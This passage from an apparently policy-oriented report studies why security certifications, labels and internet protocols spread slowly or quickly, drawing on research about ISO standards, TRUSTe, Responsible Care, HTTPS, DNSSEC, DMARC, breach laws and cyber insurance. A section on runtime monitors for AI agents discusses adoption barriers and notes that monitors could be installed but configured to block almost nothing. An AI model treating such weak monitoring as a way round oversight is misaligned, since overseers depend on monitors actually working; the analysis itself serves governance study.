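ISO/IEC 27001 has spread much more slowly than ISO 9001 (the part of ISO 9000 that firms certify against) and ISO 14001, although nearly every firm now keeps valuable information on computers. ISO's yearly survey counted fewer than 40,000 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates worldwide at the end of 2017, twelve years after the standard appeared. A decade after publication, ISO 9001 had more than 660,000 and ISO 14001 had almost 240,000.

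*Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind, 2021) is the source of these counts and also studies Germany in detail. The researchers used software to search the websites of 912,850 German firms, found 2,664 that mentioned the standard, and sorted those by hand. Only 792 of these held a certificate. About as many held none but pointed to a business partner that did, and a quarter sold advice about the standard. (A firm could fall into more than one group.) The accounting company with the payment agent could similarly advertise its model supplier's certificate, although nobody had examined the agent.

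Firms selling information and communications services made up 43% of the certified group but only about 4% of German firms without a certificate. The certified firms had 76 employees on average, more than three times as many as the rest. These figures leave out many certified firms because the software read at most 25 pages of each website. Mirtsch and colleagues checked the software against one German certifier's list of approved firms and found that it would have caught only 44% of those in their database. Large firms tended to put their certificates deeper in their websites, so the true average size of certified firms is probably higher.

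Cost may explain part of the slow spread. Mirtsch and colleagues cite a small survey of Portuguese firms, most of which had spent more than €50,000 and between six and twelve months on certification. They also cite earlier studies that found neither fewer security breaches nor economic gains among adopters. That evidence is weak because a firm cannot easily count the breaches it avoided, but it gives a finance director little reason to pay for certification unless a customer insists.

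The same review reports that ISO/IEC 27001 shows no sign yet of a bandwagon effect, in which each adoption encourages others, and that some researchers think governments may need to start one. Governments may have done so for ISO 14001. According to Mirtsch and colleagues, Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) studied that standard's spread over a decade and found that regulation and other mandatory forces mattered most early on, while trade and social expectations mattered more later.

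SOC 2, the other common security credential, is strictly a report rather than a certificate. A licensed accounting firm examines how a service company protects its customers' data and gives an opinion. The professional body for American accountants publishes the criteria, which always include security and can also include availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the safeguards on a single date. A "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months or a year, so it is closer to evidence that the company uses them in practice.

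Sellers of business software get these reports mainly because their customers' purchasing departments ask for them. A seller with 200 business customers might otherwise have to answer 200 security questionnaires and let some of those customers inspect its systems. It would much rather let one auditor inspect them and send every customer the same report. So an outside check can limit how many outsiders see a seller's secrets, as well as bring in sales. But the seller chooses which systems and optional criteria the report covers, so a buyer who only checks that a report exists may learn nothing about the product.

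### Two security labels for household devices

Governments have tried putting security labels on cameras, routers and other connected devices because shoppers do not read audit reports. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which has four levels, in October 2020. The lower two levels rely mainly on the manufacturer's declarations about matters such as default passwords and software updates, and the upper two require tests by an outside laboratory. In 2021 the government made the lowest level compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers. Finland and Germany later agreed to recognise the Singaporean label, so a manufacturer could use one application in several markets.

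The US Cyber Trust Mark, which the Federal Communications Commission approved in March 2024, had a much harder start. The mark was voluntary, and a product had to pass a test at an accredited laboratory to carry it. The commission chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead the programme and in 2025 opened an inquiry into the company's ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew from the role that December.

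Comparing two schemes in such different countries cannot prove much, and the American one ran into a political problem that had little to do with its design. But Singapore used several of the remedies for a slow start that Ozment and Schechter list. It required routers to carry the label, kept the cheapest level cheap, and made the label worth more by getting other countries to accept it. Because of the router rule, part of the label's spread was not voluntary, and cheap entry makes the label a weaker signal. Experiments are a better way than counting labels to find out whether shoppers change what they buy.

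### Who seeks a certificate

Anderson and Moore's warning about a race to the bottom draws on measurements of websites certified by TRUSTe, a company that certified sites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) compared the seals of more than 500,000 leading websites with results from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots checked downloads for spyware and entered a fresh email address into each site's forms to see how much spam followed. Edelman reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that SiteAdvisor's data marked 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, more than twice the rate for sites without the seal.

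The difference remained large when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which suggests that it did not arise only because certified sites are mostly businesses, with more chances to misbehave than a hobbyist's page. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* describes one of the certified sites he named, which by SiteAdvisor's count could send up to 320 emails a week to a visitor who entered an email address.

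SiteAdvisor's ratings are open to dispute as a measure of trustworthiness. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a potentially useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy. It said that an accreditation programme will err towards rating companies as trustworthy, while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way. It also said that some of the sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme. Saying that accreditation errs towards trust is a significant concession, since a shopper who sees a seal probably assumes that the certifier errs on the side of caution. Even so, nearly 95% of the certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests, so although the seal was a poor guide, it was not a sign of bad intent.

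Edelman (2006) blames the certifier's incentives. A certifier that earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for each refusal has little reason to write tough rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because companies generally pay their ISO auditors too, and buyers could still learn something true about a factory's management system from its ISO 14001 certificate. How much the certifier checks must also matter. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* contrasts TRUSTe, which certified sites without much verification, with BBBOnline, a stricter competing seal from the Better Business Bureau. Datamation reports that Edelman found evidence of a strong certification ethic at BBBOnline. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping future AI auditors strict through an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could take away an auditor's accreditation.

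ISO 14001 also attracted worse performers, but apparently for a different reason. King and colleagues found that certified factories produced more toxic waste, weighted by toxicity, than others of the same size in the same industry. Some members of the committee that wrote the standard had told Congress that certification would distinguish companies committed to environmental excellence. But a factory with a bad record has more to gain from a management system and more need to show its customers that it is trying. Buyers may also push hardest where improvement is easiest.

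King and colleagues conclude that the more a standard's practices help weak performers, the more reason those performers have to adopt it, and the less reliable the certificate is as a sign of who is already good. A certificate for AI agents could have the same problem. If it mostly attracts vendors that have just had an embarrassing failure, it may do a lot of good and still be a bad guide to which agent is safest today.

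### What changed after firms joined

Because firms choose whether to join a scheme, comparing members with non-members can mislead. A useless scheme will look effective if careful firms join it, and a useful one may look harmful if the firms that join are troubled. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing how fast firms improve instead of how good they are, or by modelling the decision to join.

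In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made membership conditional on joining Responsible Care, a programme in which companies checked themselves. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Thousands of people had died after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and the public mostly did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that people regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

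*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes an industry association's programme with more than 100 management practices and no pollution targets. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association did not require outside checks and had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996 to see whether the programme worked. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories above a certain size must report their releases of listed chemicals. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Large firms, well-known firms and firms with worse pollution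 records were more likely to be members.

Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for each firm's fixed characteristics, but the estimate then depends only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that membership helped, but weaker reason to think it did harm. Members may also have reported their releases more thoroughly than non-members in 1990, or already made the easy cuts, and either would make their later progress look slow.

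The industry's total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. If so, a programme could improve its industry without changing its members, and it would look like a failure in a study that only compared members with non-members.

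Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, got a more encouraging result for ISO 14001. They studied 3,709 American facilities with large enough emissions to count as major sources under clean-air law, of which 151 had a certificate by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 during which regulators listed each facility as breaking air-pollution rules. They first estimated how likely each facility was to certify, given its size, past violations, inspections and neighbourhood. They then estimated the effect of the certificate, adjusting for hidden differences between certified and uncertified facilities.

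Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they put at roughly 25 days a year. Much of this reduction comes from their model's adjustment. Without it, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. The adjustment rests on the inference that certified facilities would otherwise have done worse than average. That is plausible given what King and colleagues found, but a reader who distrusts the model has only the small unadjusted gap as evidence. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1 to about 14 percentage points.

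The study also gives some evidence on why firms join. Facilities that had been breaking the rules about half the time were more likely to certify than those that always or never complied. Frequent government inspections also made certification more likely. An ISO 14001 audit can create legal risk by uncovering violations. About 25 states gave some legal protection to firms that promptly disclosed and corrected them, but facilities in those states were no more likely to certify. This is a weak test of whether legal risk deters firms from looking for violations, because the federal environmental agency opposed the protections, so firms might not have relied on them.

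Potoski and Prakash conjecture that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 apparently changed behaviour when Responsible Care did not. Regulators and plant managers repeatedly told them that the audits stopped members from shirking, though the two researchers interviewed only three managers. Penalties explain less of the difference than one might expect. Potoski and Prakash note that ISO 14001 also does not seem to have a way of punishing members that fall short, although it requires a new audit every year.

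The penalties came from the government, which could inspect and fine these facilities whether or not they had a certificate. King and Lenox describe a similar arrangement in nuclear power, where an industry body inspected its own members and twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An outside check may therefore need somebody with the power to act on its findings, who can be outside the scheme.

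The two studies also measured different outcomes. King and Lenox measured chemical releases, while Potoski and Prakash measured legal compliance. Responsible Care's members could have become better at following the law without releasing fewer chemicals, and King and Lenox would not have detected it. A facility can break the law by violating the procedural terms of its permit, and a system of checklists and named responsibilities should be good at preventing that. When King and colleagues studied ISO 14001 using the amount of toxic waste that factories produced, they found no significant improvement after certification. Factories with a working management system did improve, with or without a certificate. King and colleagues think this is compatible with Potoski and Prakash's result, because Potoski and Prakash did not separate the effect of the system from that of the certificate. They also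 warn that most factories had held their certificates too briefly for a fair test.

Some later evidence favours the certificate. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), conclude that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less and comply better with regulations. So outside audits probably help, especially with faults that an auditor can find in documents. For example, an auditor of AI agents can easily confirm that a vendor keeps logs and has made someone responsible for reading them.

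The chemical industry eventually moved towards outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. He also says that successful schemes tend to have impartial checks, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

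Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care because American law already required factories to publish their toxic releases. King and Lenox say a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies have no duty to publish comparable yearly figures on their systems' failures. To learn whether certified vendors' agents fail less often, a researcher would need failure records from both certified and uncertified vendors, and would also have to determine which vendors were safer before certification.

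## What the spread of internet security protocols shows

Researchers can track the adoption of internet security protocols more reliably than that of management certificates. A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow when they communicate. Outsiders can usually check whether a website or mail server follows one, so researchers can scan millions of sites without relying on what the owners say. Protocols also make network effects easier to see, because what one computer gains often depends on what the computer at the other end does. Four of them make a useful comparison.

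- HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. A single website that adopts it protects its own visitors at once, since every common browser already supports it.
- DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the internet's directory, which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses, so that software can spot a forged entry. A site that signs its entry gains only if its visitors' internet providers check signatures, and providers gain little from checking until many sites sign.
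- RPKI lets the holder of a block of internet addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce a route to them. The holder gains only if other networks discard announcements that contradict the record.
- DMARC lets the owner of a domain tell mail services what to do with messages that falsely use its name. The owner and the people who would have received the fakes both gain, provided the mail services follow the instruction.

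### How HTTPS became normal

In 2015, about 30–45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS. The share reached 95–99% around 2020 and has barely changed since, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Few website owners had a legal duty to switch, but a White House policy required American federal agencies to do so. 18F (2017), a government technology team, found that those agencies had overtaken the private sector by January 2017.

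HTTPS adoption looks higher when measured by page visits than by sites, because people spend much of their time on a few big sites. Felt, Barnes and colleagues, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017), found that most desktop browsing already used HTTPS in February 2017. But only 40% of about a million leading sites offered it, and only 10% sent visitors to it automatically.

Getting a certificate was much of the difficulty for small sites. Browsers accept an HTTPS site only if a certificate authority, an organisation they trust, has confirmed that the server belongs to the domain. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) report in *Let's Encrypt* that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate in 2015. Even when the certificate arrived immediately, an administrator often needed more than an hour to install it, and had to do it again every year or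 so. A 2013 study they cite found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured.

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by a nonprofit, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues certificates for free and without human review. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, completes a small task to prove that it controls the domain, and installs the certificate. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to push owners to automate renewal. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates and had more currently valid certificates than all other authorities combined.

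A low price alone had not been enough. Another authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, and Aas and colleagues think Let's Encrypt succeeded because it was the first to be both free and automatic. They built it, so they are not neutral, but the way it spread supports their view. Around 200 hosting companies, which run websites for other people, built it into their services. One of them, Unified Layer, hosted nearly 34 million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, or 27% of the total that scanners could reach. Customers of such hosts could get HTTPS without having heard of it.

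Let's Encrypt accounts for only part of the rise in HTTPS. HTTPS was already growing before it opened, and many of its users had switched from other suppliers. Aas and colleagues found that, of 94,000 consistently popular sites that now use Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously used another authority's certificates. Its contribution was probably largest among small sites, which had been the least likely to pay for certificates.

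Google and the browser makers also put pressure on website owners. Google ranked HTTPS sites slightly higher in search results, calling this "a very lightweight signal". In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. Browsers also reserved some new features for HTTPS sites, and Felt and colleagues think popular sites switched partly to get them.

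The timing makes it hard to say how much the warnings added. Among 100 top non-Google websites, the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. Most of that rise came before the warnings, although owners may have known they were coming. The same pressure also worked better in some countries than in others. In February 2017, HTTPS accounted for 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows in the United States, but 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Felt and colleagues could not explain the difference, since website owners in all three countries dealt with the same browser and could get the same free certificates.

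Google left its strictest measure until very late. In October 2025, the Chrome team announced that from October 2026 the browser would by default ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the typical user saw less than one warning a week. If Chrome had done this in 2015, it would have interrupted people constantly, and many would have ignored the warnings or changed browser. Thompson and colleagues say that widespread adoption made the stronger measure possible. Penalizing the last few stragglers does a gatekeeper far less harm than penalizing the majority.

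### Why few domains use DNSSEC

DNSSEC dates from 1997 and remains rare. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures in 2025, and gives the rate at which signatures are checked as 36%.

A website owner who wants DNSSEC needs help from several organisations. The owner, or whoever manages the domain's directory entries, signs those entries. A matching record must then reach the registry, the organisation that runs an ending such as .com or .nl. Only a registrar, a company that sells domain names, can file that record. If any of them does nothing, the signatures are useless to visitors.

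For *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (2017), Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues tested registrars' support for DNSSEC by buying domains from them. They started with the 20 most popular registrars, which covered 54.3% of .com, .net and .org names. Only three would sign a domain that they hosted themselves. One willing registrar put the researchers' record on somebody else's domain, and another accepted a change from an email address unconnected to the account. At MeshDigital, another registrar, 60,425 domains had signing keys and would have been listed as adopters in a count of signed domains, but only four had the record that made the signatures usable.

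Price also mattered. OVH offered DNSSEC signing free to customers who asked for it, while GoDaddy charged $35 a year. According to APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017), more than 25% of the domains at OVH had working DNSSEC, compared with 0.02% at GoDaddy. OVH's customers may have been more technical, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

Some registries offered registrars financial incentives to sign domain names. According to the Swedish registry's own account, reported in CircleID (2012), a 2.5% discount on signed names had almost no effect. When the registry raised the discount to 5% for names signed by the end of the year, the number of signed domains rose from 4,000 to 172,000 almost overnight. The Dutch registry, SIDN, later gave €0.28 a year for each correctly signed name. That amount is negligible for a company with one website, but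 a registrar with 500,000 signed names would save €140,000 a year. NLnet Labs (2018) notes that such discounts pay off only across hundreds of thousands of domains.

The best evidence that the money made a difference comes from two registrars that operated in several markets. Loopia, in Sweden, completed the process by default for .se names, and KPN, in the Netherlands, did so for .nl names. When Chung and colleagues bought a .com name from each, the company signed the name but filed the matching record only when asked. Both companies already had the skills and software, and they did the last step unprompted only where a registry paid for it. The discount is the obvious motive, but another is possible, because the two companies refused or failed to explain the policy clearly.

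The gap was still wide in April 2026, when 60% of Swedish domain names but only 4.3% of .com names were signed with DNSSEC, according to StatDNS's *TLD Zone File Statistics April 2026 Reports* (2026). The Dutch share was nearly 60% by the end of 2022, according to SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security*.

However, the discounts did not bring DNSSEC to a critical mass in the Netherlands, after which the remaining owners should have joined without further help. The Dutch share was rising by only one or two percentage points a year. The number of signed .com names grew from 1.5 million at the start of 2020 to about 7 million in 2023, according to CircleID (2023), and was still about 7 million in April 2026. In Norway, the registry stopped paying discounts after 2017, but SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* quotes the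 registry's chief executive as saying that the share of signed names held steady. A temporary subsidy can apparently have a lasting effect when most of the cost comes at the beginning.

DNSSEC probably lacks momentum mainly because website owners still gain so little from it. HTTPS already protects visitors from many of the consequences of a forged address, because the fake site would normally lack a valid certificate. A related protocol, DANE, could have given owners a more direct benefit from DNSSEC, but browsers did not adopt it. Even organisations with a lot to lose have held back. According to APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018), most Dutch public-sector domains were signed in 2018, but Dutch banks had almost completely ignored DNSSEC.

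Internet providers that check signatures also take a risk. The American provider Comcast decided early to check them for all its customers. When NASA made a mistake with its keys in January 2012, Comcast's customers could not reach the agency's website. Some blamed Comcast, which would have avoided these complaints if it had not checked signatures.

A discount can also reward signing that is not secure. The Dutch and Swedish registries tested every signed name daily, so a registrar could not collect the discount for a name with a broken chain of trust. But a name can pass that test with weak cryptography, and NLnet Labs asked whether the names signed in bulk had also been signed securely. SIDN, the Dutch registry, now pays only for names signed with secure, modern algorithms, according to SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*.

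Automation might spread DNSSEC as it did HTTPS. Several national registries, including the Swedish, Swiss and Czech ones, can now pick up new keys directly from a signed domain, which removes most of the manual steps. The .com registry, which accounts for 42% of all domains, needs approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, before it can do the same. So ICANN is a gatekeeper too, but its approval process has so far held back the easier method.

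### When large networks and mailbox providers set rules

In February 2008, a Pakistani network that was trying to block YouTube inside the country announced a false route to YouTube's addresses. Other networks accepted the route, and YouTube was unreachable from much of the internet for about two hours. RPKI lets a network check such an announcement against a signed record of which networks may announce the addresses.

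For years, few networks rejected false routes, so address holders had little reason to publish records. Around 2019 and 2020, several of the largest carriers, including AT&T and NTT, began to discard routes that contradicted a published record. By the middle of 2024, records covered more than half of the routes in the older and larger part of the internet's address system.

Once the carriers began rejecting routes that contradicted a record, publishing a record protected an address holder across much of the internet. The carriers did not punish networks for staying out, since they still accept routes for which no record exists. Publishing even creates a small new risk, because an address holder that makes a mistake in its record may cut itself off. But publishing is easy, as the regional bodies that hand out addresses offer tools for it. The timing fits the explanation that the added protection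 encouraged address holders to publish, although growing concern about route hijacking could have influenced both them and the carriers.

Mailbox providers went further with DMARC. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that from February 2024 bulk senders would need a DMARC record, along with other proof that their messages were genuine. Google applied this to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. Senders that did not comply risked having their mail delayed, rejected or treated as spam. A shop that depends on its newsletter could hardly stop reaching customers who use Gmail, and many more domains published DMARC records after the announcement. Microsoft introduced a similar rule for its consumer mail service in 2025.

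The Dutch registry had tried a gentler method, a discount of 16 cents a year on the €3.40 wholesale price of a domain name with DMARC (Wullink, 2019, *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards*). Losing access to Gmail's users would cost most bulk senders far more than the discount.

But a DMARC record doesn't have to stop fake messages. The owner chooses whether receivers should reject them, put them in the spam folder or do nothing, and "do nothing" satisfied the new rules. Some owners start with that setting for a good reason, because a stricter one can block genuine mail from a payroll company or newsletter service that sends in their name. Others never change it. The mailbox providers could require everyone to have a record much more easily than they could make each company do the work needed to use a strict setting safely.

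### Comparing the four

| Protocol | Cost to the adopter | Benefit to an early adopter | Gatekeeper and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | High for small sites until late 2015, then near zero on many hosts | Immediate protection for its own visitors | Browsers warn users and withhold features; search engine gives a slightly lower rank |
| DNSSEC | Often little money, but awkward steps and a risk of going offline | Small, because many providers do not check | No general penalty for unsigned names; some registries pay discounts |
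| RPKI | Low, but a wrong record can block the owner's routes | Small until large carriers reject false routes | Carriers discard contradictory routes but accept those with no record |
| DMARC | Low for a bare record, higher for a strict setting | Some protection against impersonation | Mailbox providers may reject bulk mail or treat it as spam |

HTTPS cost less to adopt than DNSSEC, gave early adopters more benefit and had more outside pressure behind it, so comparing how widely the two were adopted cannot show which of these factors mattered most. The evidence from registrars is more useful because it holds more factors constant. Loopia and KPN each used the same staff and software for every domain name, but did not fully deploy DNSSEC where nobody paid them to.

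The registrars also show that a few decisions can account for a large number of signed domains. PCExtreme, a Dutch company, raised the signed share of its .com, .net and .org domains from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days. In Norway, ten registrars accounted for 98.4% of all signed names in September 2018. Adoption rose mostly because companies changed a default for their customers. Persuading those ten registrars would have done more to spread a safeguard than writing to every website owner in Norway.

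### How AI monitors differ

Lower prices would probably increase the adoption of AI monitors less than they increased the adoption of HTTPS. An HTTPS certificate contains a website's name and a public key, neither of which is secret. A runtime monitor has access to nearly everything an AI agent handles, so even a free one may expose customers' data to its vendor. A company can avoid this by hosting the monitor itself, but that requires some of the same kind of work that made certificates unpopular before 2015.

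A monitor can also slow the product down. Apollo Research's monitor measurably slows the agent it checks, whereas Aas and colleagues say that modern web encryption has a negligible effect on performance in typical applications. A false alarm could also stop an urgent payment. That risk makes monitors more like DNSSEC, which cautious operators avoided because a mistake could take a working website offline.

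A monitor mostly helps its own user, whether or not others have one. It therefore doesn't need a critical mass of users to be useful, but each sale also does little to encourage the next. Wider adoption does help in some cases. A seller that sees attacks on many customers can improve the product for all of them, and agents that take instructions from other companies' agents would be safer if those agents were monitored too. Neither effect seems strong enough yet to spread monitors across a whole industry.

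Enforcement would also be harder. A browser can check a website's certificate in a fraction of a second, and a mailbox provider can look up a DMARC record for every message. A company that connects to someone else's AI agent can't see whether a monitor is running, which actions it covers or how severe an action must be before the monitor intervenes. A gatekeeper could ask for an auditor's report or signed logs, but these cost more and are easier to game. If it asked only whether a monitor was installed, many companies would probably install one and set it to block almost nothing, much as domain owners publish DMARC records with a policy of taking no action.

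The most likely gatekeepers for deployers are the companies they already depend on, such as model developers, cloud providers and marketplaces for business software. A model developer could refuse to serve agents that make payments unless a monitor checks them. But a company deploying such an agent could then switch to another developer, or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer's permission. A newsletter sender can't avoid Gmail's rules this way, because it cannot move its readers to another email provider. One developer's rule would therefore be weak unless its main rivals adopted similar ones.

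Default settings look easier to copy. A company could ship its coding agent with an outside monitor switched on, and most customers would probably leave it on if it rarely got in the way. But the company would still need a reason to do this. Hosting companies got free certificates and a better product to sell, while the maker of a coding agent would have to pay for the monitor's computing or pass the cost on.

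Frontier developers are harder to influence through either defaults or the threat of being blocked. They write the defaults that deployers inherit, and they can run a new model internally for months without connecting it to any browser, carrier or mailbox provider that could block it.

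## What happened when liability rules and insurance terms changed

Courts can hold a company liable even when no browser or mailbox provider can block it. Liability makes the company pay for harm it causes, which raises *s* in the earlier formula, the share of the harm that the company bears itself.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI agent misdirects payments and its maker's customers lose 1 million a year. A monitor costing 300,000 a year would cut those losses to 400,000. If the maker has to pay for the losses, the monitor is worth buying because it saves the maker 600,000 a year, twice what it costs.

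Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a known premium. If the maker pays the same premium with or without a monitor, the monitor no longer saves it money, and it may stop using one. Economists call this moral hazard. The maker has a reason to keep the monitor if doing so lowers the premium by more than 300,000, or if the insurer refuses to cover an agent without one. Insurance can therefore remove or preserve the incentive that liability creates, depending on how closely insurers examine what they cover.

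A safe harbour directly rewards a company for taking a precaution. The law names a standard, and a company that meets it gets some protection if it is sued. The value of a safe harbour depends heavily on whether the standard prevents much harm.

### Laws that made companies report data breaches

American breach-notification laws require companies to tell people when their personal data is lost or stolen. These laws mostly don't set security standards, but they make a breach more expensive because the company has to send letters, answer calls and deal with the publicity. California adopted the first law, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. Because states adopted the laws at different times, researchers could compare states that had just adopted one with states that had not.

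*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. A manuscript of the study gives 5.7% and describes the method. Romanosky and colleagues counted identity-theft complaints from each state to the Federal Trade Commission in half-year periods from 2002 to 2009. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. States with a lot of identity theft did not adopt the laws sooner than others, which makes it less likely that the laws were only a response to the problem.

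The estimate is not very firm, and the manuscript gives a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. When measured as complaints per 100,000 people, the effect shrinks to about 4% and is only marginally significant. HP Labs Blog's *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) reports that a 2008 draft, which could not have included the last year of data, found "no statistically significant effect".

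The size of the effect is also a little puzzling. The complaints cover every kind of identity theft, including theft that starts with a lost wallet. In the surveys that Romanosky and colleagues cite, businesses were the known source of at most 35% of cases. If the laws affected only those cases, a 5.7% drop in all complaints would require those cases to fall by at least 16%. That would be a large effect for a law that mainly makes companies send letters, so something else may explain part of the drop.

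The study also doesn't show whether companies improved their security or people protected themselves after a warning. Few people seem to have acted on the warnings. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered. But the effect was clearest about a year after a law took effect and was no longer significant after 18 months, which looks more like temporary alarm than a lasting improvement in security. Stricter laws, which among other things let victims sue, worked no better than weaker ones.

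Perhaps a breach still cost companies too little. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, and a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%.

The number of reported breaches would have been a poor measure of success, because the laws made companies report more breaches. A law requiring AI companies to report accidents would distort a count of AI accidents in the same way.

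### What cyber insurers asked of their clients

In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that insurers would give discounts to companies with safer software, and that good security would then pay for itself. In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (2020), Woods and Moore examined whether this had happened. They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, who decide whom to insure and at what price, and drew on earlier studies of application forms, claims and insurers' filings with American regulators.

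Cyber insurers asked little of their clients. Application forms collected only basic information about a client's technology, and large clients often skipped the form in favour of a phone call, in which some questions went unanswered. One underwriter said of discounts that "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Policies rarely made cover depend on basic precautions such as installing security updates. One insurer did refuse to pay a hospital group, Cottage Health, which had kept factory-default settings and run systems too old to update, despite having stated otherwise in its application. Many in the industry thought Cottage Health should have negotiated the terms that allowed the refusal out of its contract.

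Part of the explanation is that brokers who earn a percentage of the premium gain by finding broad cover with few conditions. Brokers sent clients to the insurers that asked the fewest questions, so an insurer that demanded better security would have lost business to its competitors. The card companies avoided this problem by jointly writing and enforcing one standard, PCI DSS, but Woods and Moore think that insurers who did the same would probably break competition law. Discounts were also too small to matter much, because most security measures cost far more than they save in premiums. A company that already had good security could collect a discount without changing anything.

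Insurers did change what happened after an attack. All nine underwriters said that the lawyers and specialists insurers send to clients after an incident reduce losses. Insurers benefit from this help immediately, but the savings from preventing an attack are hard to see in their accounts.

Nine interviews is a small sample, and underwriters may describe their own trade too favourably. The best independent evidence comes from the regulatory filings, which insurers did not write for researchers. In one study of 235 filings, 45% of the pricing formulas did not factor in the client's security. The industry's own survey data are consistent with this. When the data company Advisen surveyed 395 insurance professionals in 2017, only 15% said that events such as the WannaCry attack had a moderate or significant effect on underwriting, and 45% said they had none. The most favourable account that Woods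 and Moore discuss relies on what insurers said at conferences and in marketing material.

Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, became much more expensive around 2020. One attack can hit many of an insurer's clients at once, so lenient underwriting became dangerous for insurers. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that ransomware disrupted the old pattern and created an opportunity for insurers that could price the risk accurately and push clients towards better security.

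Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, was the best known of the new demands. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics maker, after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had declared that it used multi-factor authentication but had protected only its firewall this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The application form had apparently led the company to adopt the tool on paper but not in practice, and Travelers discovered this only after the attack.

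It is hard to tell how many companies adopted multi-factor authentication because of their insurers. It makes a stolen password much less useful, and the attacks that frightened insurers also frightened their clients, so many would have adopted it anyway. Figures from insurers and brokers cannot easily settle this, since they mostly describe companies that bought insurance. Policies come up for renewal at different times of year, so a researcher could compare similar companies that faced the insurers' new questions a few months apart. Even after the ransomware losses, the introduction to *Market Incentives* (Decker), a case study with extensive input from the insurance industry, lists insurance among the "relatively untapped" ways to improve security.

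### Ohio's reward for following a standard

In 2018, Ohio gave companies a legal incentive to maintain a written security programme. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe Harbor Requirements* (2018), a company with such a programme has a defence against claims that poor security caused a data breach. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the company must follow it. A small company can have a more modest programme than a bank.

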